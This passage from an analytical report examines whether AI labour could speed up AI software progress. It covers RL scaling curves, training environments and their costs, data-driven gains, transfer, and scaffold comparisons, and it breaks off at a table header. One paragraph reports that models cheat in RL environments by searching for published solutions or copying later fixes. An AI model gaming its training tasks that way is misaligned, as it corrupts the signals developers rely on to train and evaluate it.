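The new score is also above the old ceiling, so the old recipe could not have reached it with any amount of compute. This is a problem for researchers who express a software improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match it. Halving C_mid is exactly equivalent to doubling compute, but raising the ceiling has no finite equivalent once the score passes the old ceiling.

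Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by predicting the later part of a run from the earlier part. Their first trials used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and comparisons of the finished recipe used 16,000. In the largest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0. Three repeats of one run produced ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 between ceilings as noise.

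This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but only when the model and training data are held fixed. In these experiments, more compute meant more passes over the same 53,000 or so problems. A company that adds new problems as it scales up may not hit the same ceiling.

### Straight-line fits

Many RL runs stop long before the ceiling comes into view. For these, Shen and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

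R = R_ref + S × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and S is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in compute. The line approximates the middle of the sigmoid but overestimates the score at higher compute.

In the worked example, the slope at the midpoint is 0.23 per tenfold increase in compute, so a straight line drawn there predicts 0.63 at ten times the compute and 0.86 at a hundred times, well above the ceiling of 0.6. The imaginary company also scored 0.63, so an analyst using the line would credit the whole gain to compute and none to the new recipe.

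Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight-line and sigmoid forms on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of training, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over those 200 steps the fits were often almost identical. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a run trained on mathematics and code followed the sigmoid and flattened out. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

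Cheng and colleagues also mention that Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark. That is useful evidence that RL was still improving scores over the range Meta tested, but it can't show how much further they could rise.

Both forms leave out how good the model was before RL began. In the chess experiment, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more pretraining tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. Cursor gave a smaller Qwen coding model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then trained each version with the same RL recipe and compute. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards, a difference that came from pretraining because the RL was identical.

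The size of the starting model also matters. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much RL compute. Anyone who counted only RL compute would record a sixfold efficiency gain, even though the developer had just started with a bigger model.

### What a better recipe adds at equal compute

Recipe gains are clearest in experiments that change one thing and keep compute the same. Khatri and colleagues found a large gain from higher numerical precision. The chips that generated answers and the chips that adjusted the weights computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and RL is sensitive to such mismatches. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

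Changing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into adjustments to the weights, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Training on more problems at a time and letting the model write longer answers did too, though both slowed progress at first. Other choices, such as how the researchers averaged the loss or normalized the scores, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. The same was true of PipelineRL, a way of coordinating the chips that sends new weights immediately to the ones generating answers, so that they spend less time idle.

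The division between ceiling and speed is less clear than this suggests. When Khatri and colleagues reverted one choice at a time in their finished recipe, ScaleRL, the ceilings all stayed within the 0.02 margin, even for the loss function and the precision fix. Most of the remaining differences were in speed. Improvements to RL seem to overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for pretraining. But the precision fix helped again on the larger model, which suggests that some choices matter only in certain settings.

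The ranking of recipes can also change as compute grows. A recipe that performs best in a short trial may have a lower ceiling and fall behind in a longer run, so a comparison at equal compute should use roughly as much compute as the developer uses in practice.

The answer can also depend on the unit of compute. PipelineRL saves GPU-hours, but a count in FLOP would miss much of that saving because idle chips do no arithmetic. Shen and colleagues chose FLOP to isolate the algorithm from such engineering. For a software-only explosion, GPU-hours are probably the better unit, since the number of chips stays fixed and an AI system that kept them busier would be making real software progress.

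Outsiders can't run these comparisons on commercial models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how well o1's recipe would have done with o3's compute, so the improvement from o1 to o3 has to count as a mix of compute and software gains.

### Ord's estimate of the returns to RL compute

Ord tries to measure how much RL compute improves performance, using charts that OpenAI published. In the charts from the launch of o1, a 100-fold increase in inference compute, which means longer reasoning on each question, raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. On a later chart that includes o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

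Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Earlier research suggests that a hundredfold increase in training compute, like the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, matching that jump would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by November 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expected a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which cheap RL scaling would end.

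Ord calls the comparison with pretraining an educated guess and notes that companies other than OpenAI have kept their training curves confidential. Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task that a model can already solve sometimes. But it finds the evidence on RL thin, because the slopes were read from a few points on charts with no numbers on their axes. Ord can answer the point about the axes with a later version of the o1 chart, which included the relative amounts of compute and confirmed the hundredfold range.

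Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute to a hundredfold one, the same as for inference. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs, so this only illustrates how much Ord's estimate could change. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL compute while RL was a small part of its costs.

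OpenAI may also have improved its training recipe between o1 and o3, which would complicate the comparison between them. If it did, compute alone contributed even less than Ord calculates. Ord also observes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on two benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But he infers that increase from the pattern, so it can't also confirm the pattern.

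Ord concluded that inference was the remaining way to scale compute, since pretraining had stalled and RL was near its limit. OpenAI has since scaled up pretraining again for GPT-5.5, which counts against this conclusion. If the chess results hold for larger models, a stronger pretrained model also makes each increase in RL compute more valuable. Ord's budget arithmetic has held up better because it doesn't depend on assumptions about slopes. Once RL takes half of a training budget, multiplying RL compute by ten takes several times more chips or time, however good the recipe is.

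### How much a model can learn from each attempt

RL might use compute so poorly because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, as Ord argued in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. DeepSeek-R1's first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so the score provided less than 0.0001 bits per token, a tiny fraction of what pretraining provides.

The success or failure of an attempt carries the most information, one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, this falls to about 0.47 bits, and at 99% to about 0.08. Making a model very reliable at something it already does well could therefore take a great deal of compute.

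Ord warns that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn and may be a poor guide to what it does learn. The recipe also affects how much of the signal a developer uses. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems from a batch when every attempt got the same score, and stopped using problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the ceiling in their early trials. They keep the developer from wasting compute on attempts that carry almost no information, though the limit of one bit per pass-or-fail attempt still applies.

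A few bits may also be enough if the model has already learned useful strategies in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues compared a Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Choosing among three known strategies takes less than two bits. This would explain how such a weak signal can produce large gains, at least where the model already has a good strategy to choose. It doesn't establish whether the resulting skills transfer to untrained tasks.

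### Gains from longer reasoning at use

A reasoning model may also score better because it writes more before it answers. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic probably built it from. RL improved the score somewhat at the same length, but it also let the model make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning, which raised the score much more. According to Ord, RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but getting their best results could make each use 30 times as expensive.

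Comparing the models at the same number of tokens separates the effect of training from the effect of extra tokens. Suppose an old model scores 40% using 1,000 tokens and a new one scores 75% using 10,000. If the new model scores 45% when limited to 1,000 tokens, training accounts for 5 of the 35 points and the extra tokens for 30. This split is partly a convention, because if the old model would have gained nothing from 10,000 tokens, the 30 points required both the training and the tokens. Epoch AI similarly points out that earlier models could not do many of METR's tasks, however much inference they used.

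RL can also reduce the amount of inference compute a model needs. In the chess experiment, RML made all the models better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but it barely changed how many puzzles the larger models solved at least once in 16 attempts. RL mostly let those larger models solve in one attempt what they could already solve in several, so training compute replaced inference compute. Cursor saw a broader improvement in Composer 2, whose average score and best score over several attempts both rose during RL.

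A fixed stock of chips can support fewer AI researchers if each one reasons for longer. If each research task needs 30 times as many tokens, the same chips can complete only about a thirtieth as many tasks in a given time. A model might then look more capable on a benchmark while adding little to the total amount of research.

Epoch AI replies that this burden doesn't last because the price of a given capability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Some of the general price decline comes from better chips, which would not help if the stock of chips were frozen. Epoch AI also cautions that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models.

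Still, part of the saving comes from software. Cursor penalized Composer 2 for unnecessary length, more heavily on easy tasks, and the model learned habits such as making several tool calls at once. Savings like these also allow more RL on the same chips, because most of the work in RL is running the model. In a typical run, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of 80 chips to generate answers and 16 to adjust the weights.

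In the table, "compute" includes pretraining, RL and inference compute, and "mixed" means that the public evidence isn't enough to separate gains due to compute from gains due to the recipe. The last row relies on Cursor's own description of Composer 2.5.

| Example | What changed | Type of gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's AIME score rises from 33% to 66% | 100 times more RL compute | Compute | Ord |
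| ScaleRL run continues from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours | More RL compute, same recipe | Compute | Khatri and colleagues |
| Qwen coding model earns higher rewards after identical RL | More continued pretraining | Compute | Cursor |
| Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Recipe | Khatri and colleagues |
| PipelineRL approaches the ceiling faster | Less idle time on the same chips | Recipe | Khatri and colleagues |
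| Longer answers during RL raise the ceiling | A new length limit, with more compute per attempt | Mixed | Khatri and colleagues |
| o1 to o3 | 10 times more RL compute and an undisclosed recipe | Mixed | Epoch AI |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7 | RL, and reasoning about 30 times longer | Mixed, largely inference compute | Ord |
| FrontierMath score of 27% with 5 million tokens instead of 43 million | A newer model with undisclosed training compute | Mixed | Epoch AI |
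| Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 | Continued pretraining, synthetic data and RL on the same base model | Mixed | Cursor |

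## How to judge whether AI labour can scale up training environments and data

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems levels off, as it did in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues, so further gains require new tasks as well as better training recipes. Companies now buy many of these tasks from firms that pay experts to write them. These experts, like human researchers, are an outside input, so progress that depends on hiring more of them is not self-sustaining. AI labour could remove that dependence if it produced tasks good enough to train on and companies had enough chips to train on them all.

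### How an environment is built and checked

For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI companies. One of their examples is an environment that copies Airbnb. Its starting state is a simulated website with listings, prices and filters, and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. The tools let the model click on parts of the page and type into fields, and the grader checks the final answer. One copied website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds only one because new coding environments cost little to set up.

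The builder then has to check that the task can be solved. A broken filter could make the right listing impossible to find, so every attempt would fail however capable the model was. A person can check by solving the task without seeing the answer. For coding tasks, the check can be automatic because the original programmers' fix is on record. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek (2025) accepted a bug-fixing environment only if the recorded fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

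Difficulty matters too, because a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As models improve, tasks become too easy, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones.

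The interviewees' biggest concern was cheating. A model might search for a published solution, or look through a project's later versions and copy the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision. Even when a model doesn't cheat, the grader can be too crude, since many programs pass the same tests and some are much better designed than others.

People still decide which kinds of work to train on, supply expert knowledge of what a good result looks like, and control quality. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, and the main bottleneck was managing them and checking their work. A researcher worried about contractors who quietly let a language model do the job. Another complained about the many buggy website copies that developers had produced by letting a model write the code. The industry already uses AI labour, and some of the output is useless for training.

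### Prices and suppliers

More than 35 companies sell environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. A copied website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few software-engineering tasks reach $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much.

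Older data suppliers such as Surge and Mercor also sell environments, and their main advantage is a large workforce that they can assign quickly. AI companies build some environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. These figures come mainly from private conversations with people in the industry, so they are a rough range at best.

Spending on environments is large but well below spending on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. OpenAI is larger than Anthropic, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap.

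### Pipelines in which models do the building

DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, on about 85,000 agent tasks. For 4,417 of them, an AI agent built the whole environment. Given a category such as trip planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for searching it. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solved it, and a second program that checked the solution. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised the programs until it passed. The agent then made the task harder and repeated the process.

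This works because some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. In one example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a short program can check it. After generating the tasks, DeepSeek ran RL on them and kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

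The surviving tasks were hard. On a random sample of 50, an earlier version of the model that had generated them succeeded 12% of the time, and the best commercial model succeeded 62% of the time. A model can therefore write tasks that it usually fails, at least when a program can do the checking.

But the generated environments accounted for only about 5% of the agent tasks. The largest group, about 50,000 search tasks, used the real web. One agent wrote questions about obscure subjects, several others tried to answer them, and another kept only the questions for which the reference answer was right and all the other answers were wrong. Another 25,000 or so tasks came from bug reports and fixes on GitHub. An AI agent set up the software for these, but people had supplied the problems and solutions. The finished model scored well with tools that weren't used in its training. An RL budget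 of more than 10% of the pretraining cost also contributed to those scores, so they don't measure how much the generated tasks helped.

DeepSeek also generated training data from its own models. It used RL to train a specialist model in each of several fields, including mathematics, programming and search, then used these models to generate examples for training a single general model. The general model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and further RL closed the gap.

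*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, describes WorkForge, a more recent pipeline that covers office work. Experts write down how they do a job, such as marking a class test and explaining the common mistakes. An AI agent then finds real files that fit the job, and the pipeline extracts facts from them that a grader can check. It uses those facts to write the task, a hidden solution plan and about 22 grading criteria. One expert's description can yield many tasks with different files. The pipeline produced 16,665 tasks in 40 fields, with an average of 42 files each.

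The researchers recorded AI agents doing these tasks and fine-tuned other models to imitate the recordings, so this is a test of generated data rather than of RL. A Qwen model with no earlier post-training rose from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and from 5.0 to 21.3 on APEX-Agents, a similar test. A second Qwen model that had already been through post-training gained much less, rising from 79.4 to 82.4 on GDPval and from 25.7 to 29.9 on APEX-Agents. The second model's gains better indicate how much such data would add to a finished commercial model. More data kept helping, and using 16 times as many recordings raised the first model's score on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, by 13 points.

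Other pipelines automate more of the checking. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, in which one agent builds the environment for a coding task, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem statement. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes each web task along with a program that inspects the site's final state and returns pass or fail.

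Without such checks, generated environments are unreliable. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks in raw model-generated web environments were feasible. Three rounds of checking and repair raised this to 90.7%, and further rounds added little. Models trained in the repaired environments also learned more. Generated tasks can also look harder than they are. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a model writes in a single pass often have convoluted wording but are easy for a model of similar ability. DeepSeek's method of making each task harder step by step seems to avoid this problem.

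Graders that run code have done better than graders that rely on a model's opinion. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that training a model on generated reasoning tasks with code-based checkers worked better than training it on answers written by another model. For office work, where code can check a total but not the quality of an argument, a mixture of the two seems best. When the WorkForge researchers used only programs or only a language model to choose which recordings to train on, the trained models scored about 11 on APEX-Agents. Using both raised the score to 15.4. But the researchers admit that experts have done little to calibrate the graders, which judge only the finished product.

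### How much of software progress is data

The supply of data matters more if most of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms came from data. Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because the term usually also covers better data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly web pages, while Qwen3's included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions that resemble the benchmarks.

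Millidge treats RL as an exception, a real algorithmic advance, but says it depended on earlier improvements in data. He compares the billions that companies spend on expert-written examples and environments to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. He argues that if models need this much help, they still lack the general ability to learn that advanced AI would require. He concedes that his case rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from.

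*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports an experiment very close to this. It combined a model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the trained models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data increased compute efficiency 12-fold (1.51-fold a year) and better model recipes increased it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year). Changing both together increased it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two separate gains multiply to 44-fold, so they probably overlap a good deal.

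The result supports Millidge, but only for small pretraining runs. Small models have little spare capacity, so poor text may hurt them more than large ones. Many changes to model design are meant to keep very large runs stable, and an experiment of this size would miss that benefit. The datasets were also mostly different selections from the same archive of web pages. They included no synthetic or expert-written data, which is central to Millidge's explanation of Qwen3.

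Cunningham and colleagues list dependence on data among the best arguments against an acceleration, but they distinguish pretraining data from post-training data. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost, because better filtering adds little once a developer has found the best pages on the web. Extra money and labour might increase the supply of post-training data, and AI could do some of that labour. They add that people are only beginning to learn how to build good RL environments and that AI systems could help design future ones.

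The DeepSeek and WorkForge pipelines give this argument some support. However, most of DeepSeek's agent tasks drew on the web or on code that people had written, and WorkForge depends on experts' descriptions and real files, so AI is still building on human material rather than replacing it. That could still be enough for a long period of fast progress if AI can make many useful tasks from a small amount of human material. AI may also be able to speed up improvements in pretraining data. The post on Patel's site credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that many past improvements in datasets came from the kind of trial and error that automated researchers could do. Finding the remaining improvements sooner would speed up progress for a while, but it would not increase the amount of data on the web.

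### A budget for one task

AI companies pay to train on a task as well as to make it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the training cost. They expected an attempt at a leading company's task to take about 500,000 tokens by the summer of 2026, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4. At that price, 64 attempts cost $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which sells RL environments and would benefit if AI companies bought more expensive ones.

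Erdil and colleagues conclude from this that saving money on tasks is a false economy, because a bad $100 task wastes $2,400 of compute. The $15 price is what customers pay, which probably exceeds the cost of running the model. They justify using it by arguing that the company could have sold the same chip time to customers. The length of an attempt affects the compute cost just as much. With the 100,000 tokens they considered typical in August 2025, the five runs would cost only $480.

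The same figures can show what automation would save. Suppose a person writes a sound task for $1,000, while each candidate task written by a model costs $50 in compute. The developer tests every task up to 100 times and stops at the first success. At a 5% pass rate, a sound task needs about 20 attempts, which cost $150. A broken task uses all 100 attempts, which cost $750, before the developer discards it. The table applies the feasibility rates for web environments before and after repair, and leaves out the cost of the repairs.

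| Cost per usable task | Written by a person | Generated, 48.6% feasible | Generated, 90.7% feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | $1,000 | $103 | $55 |
| Testing | $150 | $943 | $227 |
| Training, five runs | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Total | $3,550 | $3,446 | $2,682 |
| Compute only | $2,550 | $3,446 | $2,682 |

Automation saves almost nothing when generation is unreliable, because the cost of testing broken tasks cancels out the savings on writing. It saves about a quarter when generation is reliable. If compute costs a tenth of the public price, that saving rises to nearly four-fifths, because the person's $1,000 then makes up most of the total cost.

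With the stock of chips fixed, the last row matters most. Each generated task uses slightly more compute than one written by a person, whatever the price of a token. If chips already limit how many tasks a company can train on, free tasks will not raise that number. In that case, automation would help only if the model learned more per attempt from generated tasks. But if a shortage of good tasks limits training, as the complaints about quality control suggest, automation could bring a large gain until chips become the limit.

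Fine-tuning on demonstrations costs much less because it needs only one good attempt per task. At Grok 4's price, WorkForge's recordings, which average about 76,000 tokens each, would cost roughly $19,000. But a model that only imitates recordings is unlikely to become much more capable than the model that made them, so this method is better for catching up with the frontier than for advancing it.

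### Whether trained skills transfer

Even a large supply of tasks would cover only a small part of the work people do. How much that matters depends on whether training on some tasks improves performance on others. Ord suspects that RL brings narrower gains than pretraining, partly because each attempt gives the model little information.

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its performance on coding, but not on every other kind of task. Mathematics training also had a surprising benefit for Qwen on BoxNet, a puzzle that was not in the training set. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it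 solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

Their explanation is that RL strengthens whichever strategies worked in training, so a model gets better at new tasks that need those strategies and worse at tasks that need ones training made rarer. Imitation was riskier than RL. After fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model still improved on some tests of knowledge and planning.

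Transfer looks more reliable between similar kinds of work. *ReSyn* found that RL on generated puzzles raised scores on two standard reasoning benchmarks by 14% and 27% in relative terms, and DeepSeek's model handled unfamiliar tools. But even a change of scaffold, the program a model runs in, can reduce the benefit. In the WorkForge experiments, a model trained on recordings from the coding program Claude Code scored 24.2 on Agents' Last Exam when run in Claude Code, while a model trained on recordings from another program, OpenClaw, scored 16.1 in the same setup. On a benchmark run in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model led by 6.2 points.

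These results fit Ord's hypothesis but do not test it directly. A direct test would compare RL with additional pretraining that produced the same gain in mathematics, and measure which improved other abilities more. The experiments also used small models and a few kinds of task, whereas leading companies train on many kinds at once. Training on more kinds of task might make transfer more common, or it might only leave fewer tasks untrained.

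Narrow gains would not necessarily prevent a software-only explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, and progress in these could accelerate while other abilities lag behind. Companies can train models directly for some of these abilities. In some existing environments, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and the training time and a test score are enough to grade the result. Training a model to choose research directions this way would be much harder, because learning the outcome of one choice might take months and a lot of compute for experiments, and RL would need dozens of such attempts.

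## How to test whether a scaffold's gain compounds or is used up

A developer can also make a model better at research by rewriting the scaffold around it. This is useful when the stock of chips is fixed, because the rewrite needs no training run and every copy of the model can use it the same day. The gains compound if the better scaffold helps AI researchers find the next improvement sooner. A scaffold that only raises scores gives research a one-time boost, which may disappear when the next model no longer needs the scaffold.

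Three experiments can help determine whether a scaffold's gain compounds or is used up. A swap test runs one model in two scaffolds with the same token budget, so that the better one can't win merely by using more tokens. A carry-over test repeats the comparison on the next model to see whether the gain survives. A speed test has AI researchers work in each scaffold and measures how quickly they produce further improvements. Only the speed test can show compounding, since a scaffold could help every future model with ordinary coding without speeding up research.

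Small gains that compound can overtake a large one that doesn't. Suppose one scaffold makes AI researchers 1.5 times as productive but leads to no further gains. Another makes them only 1.1 times as productive, but they use it to find another 1.1-fold gain, and so on. After four cycles the small gains multiply to 1.46, and after ten they reach 2.59. If every cycle takes the same amount of work, the cycles also get shorter, and all ten take only as long as about 6.8 cycles at the original speed. But if each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5%), ten cycles multiply to only 1.21. Several successful cycles are therefore weak evidence of continued compounding unless we know whether the gains are shrinking.

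These factors refer to research output per chip-hour. Benchmark scores are in different units, so a rise from 50% to 75% doesn't mean a model does research 1.5 times as fast.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for improvements of this sort, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they score a model trained with compute C, with and without the improvement. They then estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the improvement, and divide C′ by C.

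"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates how much extra training compute would match the gains from published work on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and data for further training. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Any extra training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the available results showed only that a small model with the improvement beat a larger model without it.

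Scaffolds were the hardest to measure. The best case was LATS, a program in which a model tries several lines of action, tests them and returns to the most promising. GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Since GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much training compute, the gain was equivalent to at least 10 times more training compute. But LATS also used about 80 times as much inference compute, so the token budgets weren't equal, and nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the design. On a question-answering test, the estimate was about 400 times, from only two data points. Davidson and colleagues gave no number for several other scaffolds, because a plain language model often can't do the task at all, which leaves no amount of compute to compare with.

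The gain also depends on the model. Asking a model to reason step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on several of the original tests, but less on newer models and different tests. Gundlach and colleagues later redefined the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. They used it for pretraining, but scaffold gains should be measured the same way, because a gain of 10 measured on GPT-3.5 may not hold for models of a different size or date.

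### One model in two scaffolds

The largest recent difference between two scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, with both results published on the same day.

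The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record of a game grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters. In the official July harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also lost the oldest moves. Turning on the two settings that address these losses raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

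Extra tokens can't explain Astra's gain either. On games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter, and its best run there cost $18,817, versus $26,098 for its best Standard run. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this beats the best Standard score by 34 points.

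The swap produced a real gain, but it is weaker evidence of software progress than its size suggests. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and already used both features in its products. The Standard harness removed something the model had learned to rely on, and the Provider Adapter restored it. ARC Prize keeps the plainer version to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, a choice it defended after OpenAI's July results, according to The Decoder. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW admits its own launch coverage did, and so credited the new model with the effect of the harness.

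Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, similarly claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% in the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. No outside evaluator has confirmed this.

Elsewhere, elaborate scaffolds have added little. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with the commercial coding programs Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a bare loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several propose an action and others rate the proposals. Each model initially got the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

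METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests it may have done worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget hardly changed its result.

In METR's tests, a bare loop had caught up with a carefully engineered product on long software tasks, but METR doesn't conclude that commercial scaffolds are useless. They are made for a person who checks in on the work, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a test run in Codex by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR's versions of both programs were also imperfect. ARC Prize noticed a similar result in a contest on ARC-AGI-3, where the best run of one prize-winning entry had all of the entry's extra components switched off.

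### Carrying the scaffold to another model

Systems that rewrite their own scaffold suit a carry-over test, because their designers can finish the search with one model and then change only the model. The best-known is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which started from a coding agent with two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive studied the logs of its earlier attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code to create a new agent. The new agent then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. Over the run, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

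Some of the new features were better tools, such as an editor that could change a few lines instead of a whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, which uses more tokens. Part of the rise to 50% therefore came from using more inference compute.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that gives the agent more evidence to learn from. Before rewriting its code, an agent compares its attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. The table shows what happened when researchers moved the finished scaffolds to other models, along with results for OpenAI's two settings on ARC-AGI-3. Scores are percentages, and the ARC-AGI-3 rows use different sets of games.

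| Change of scaffold | Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
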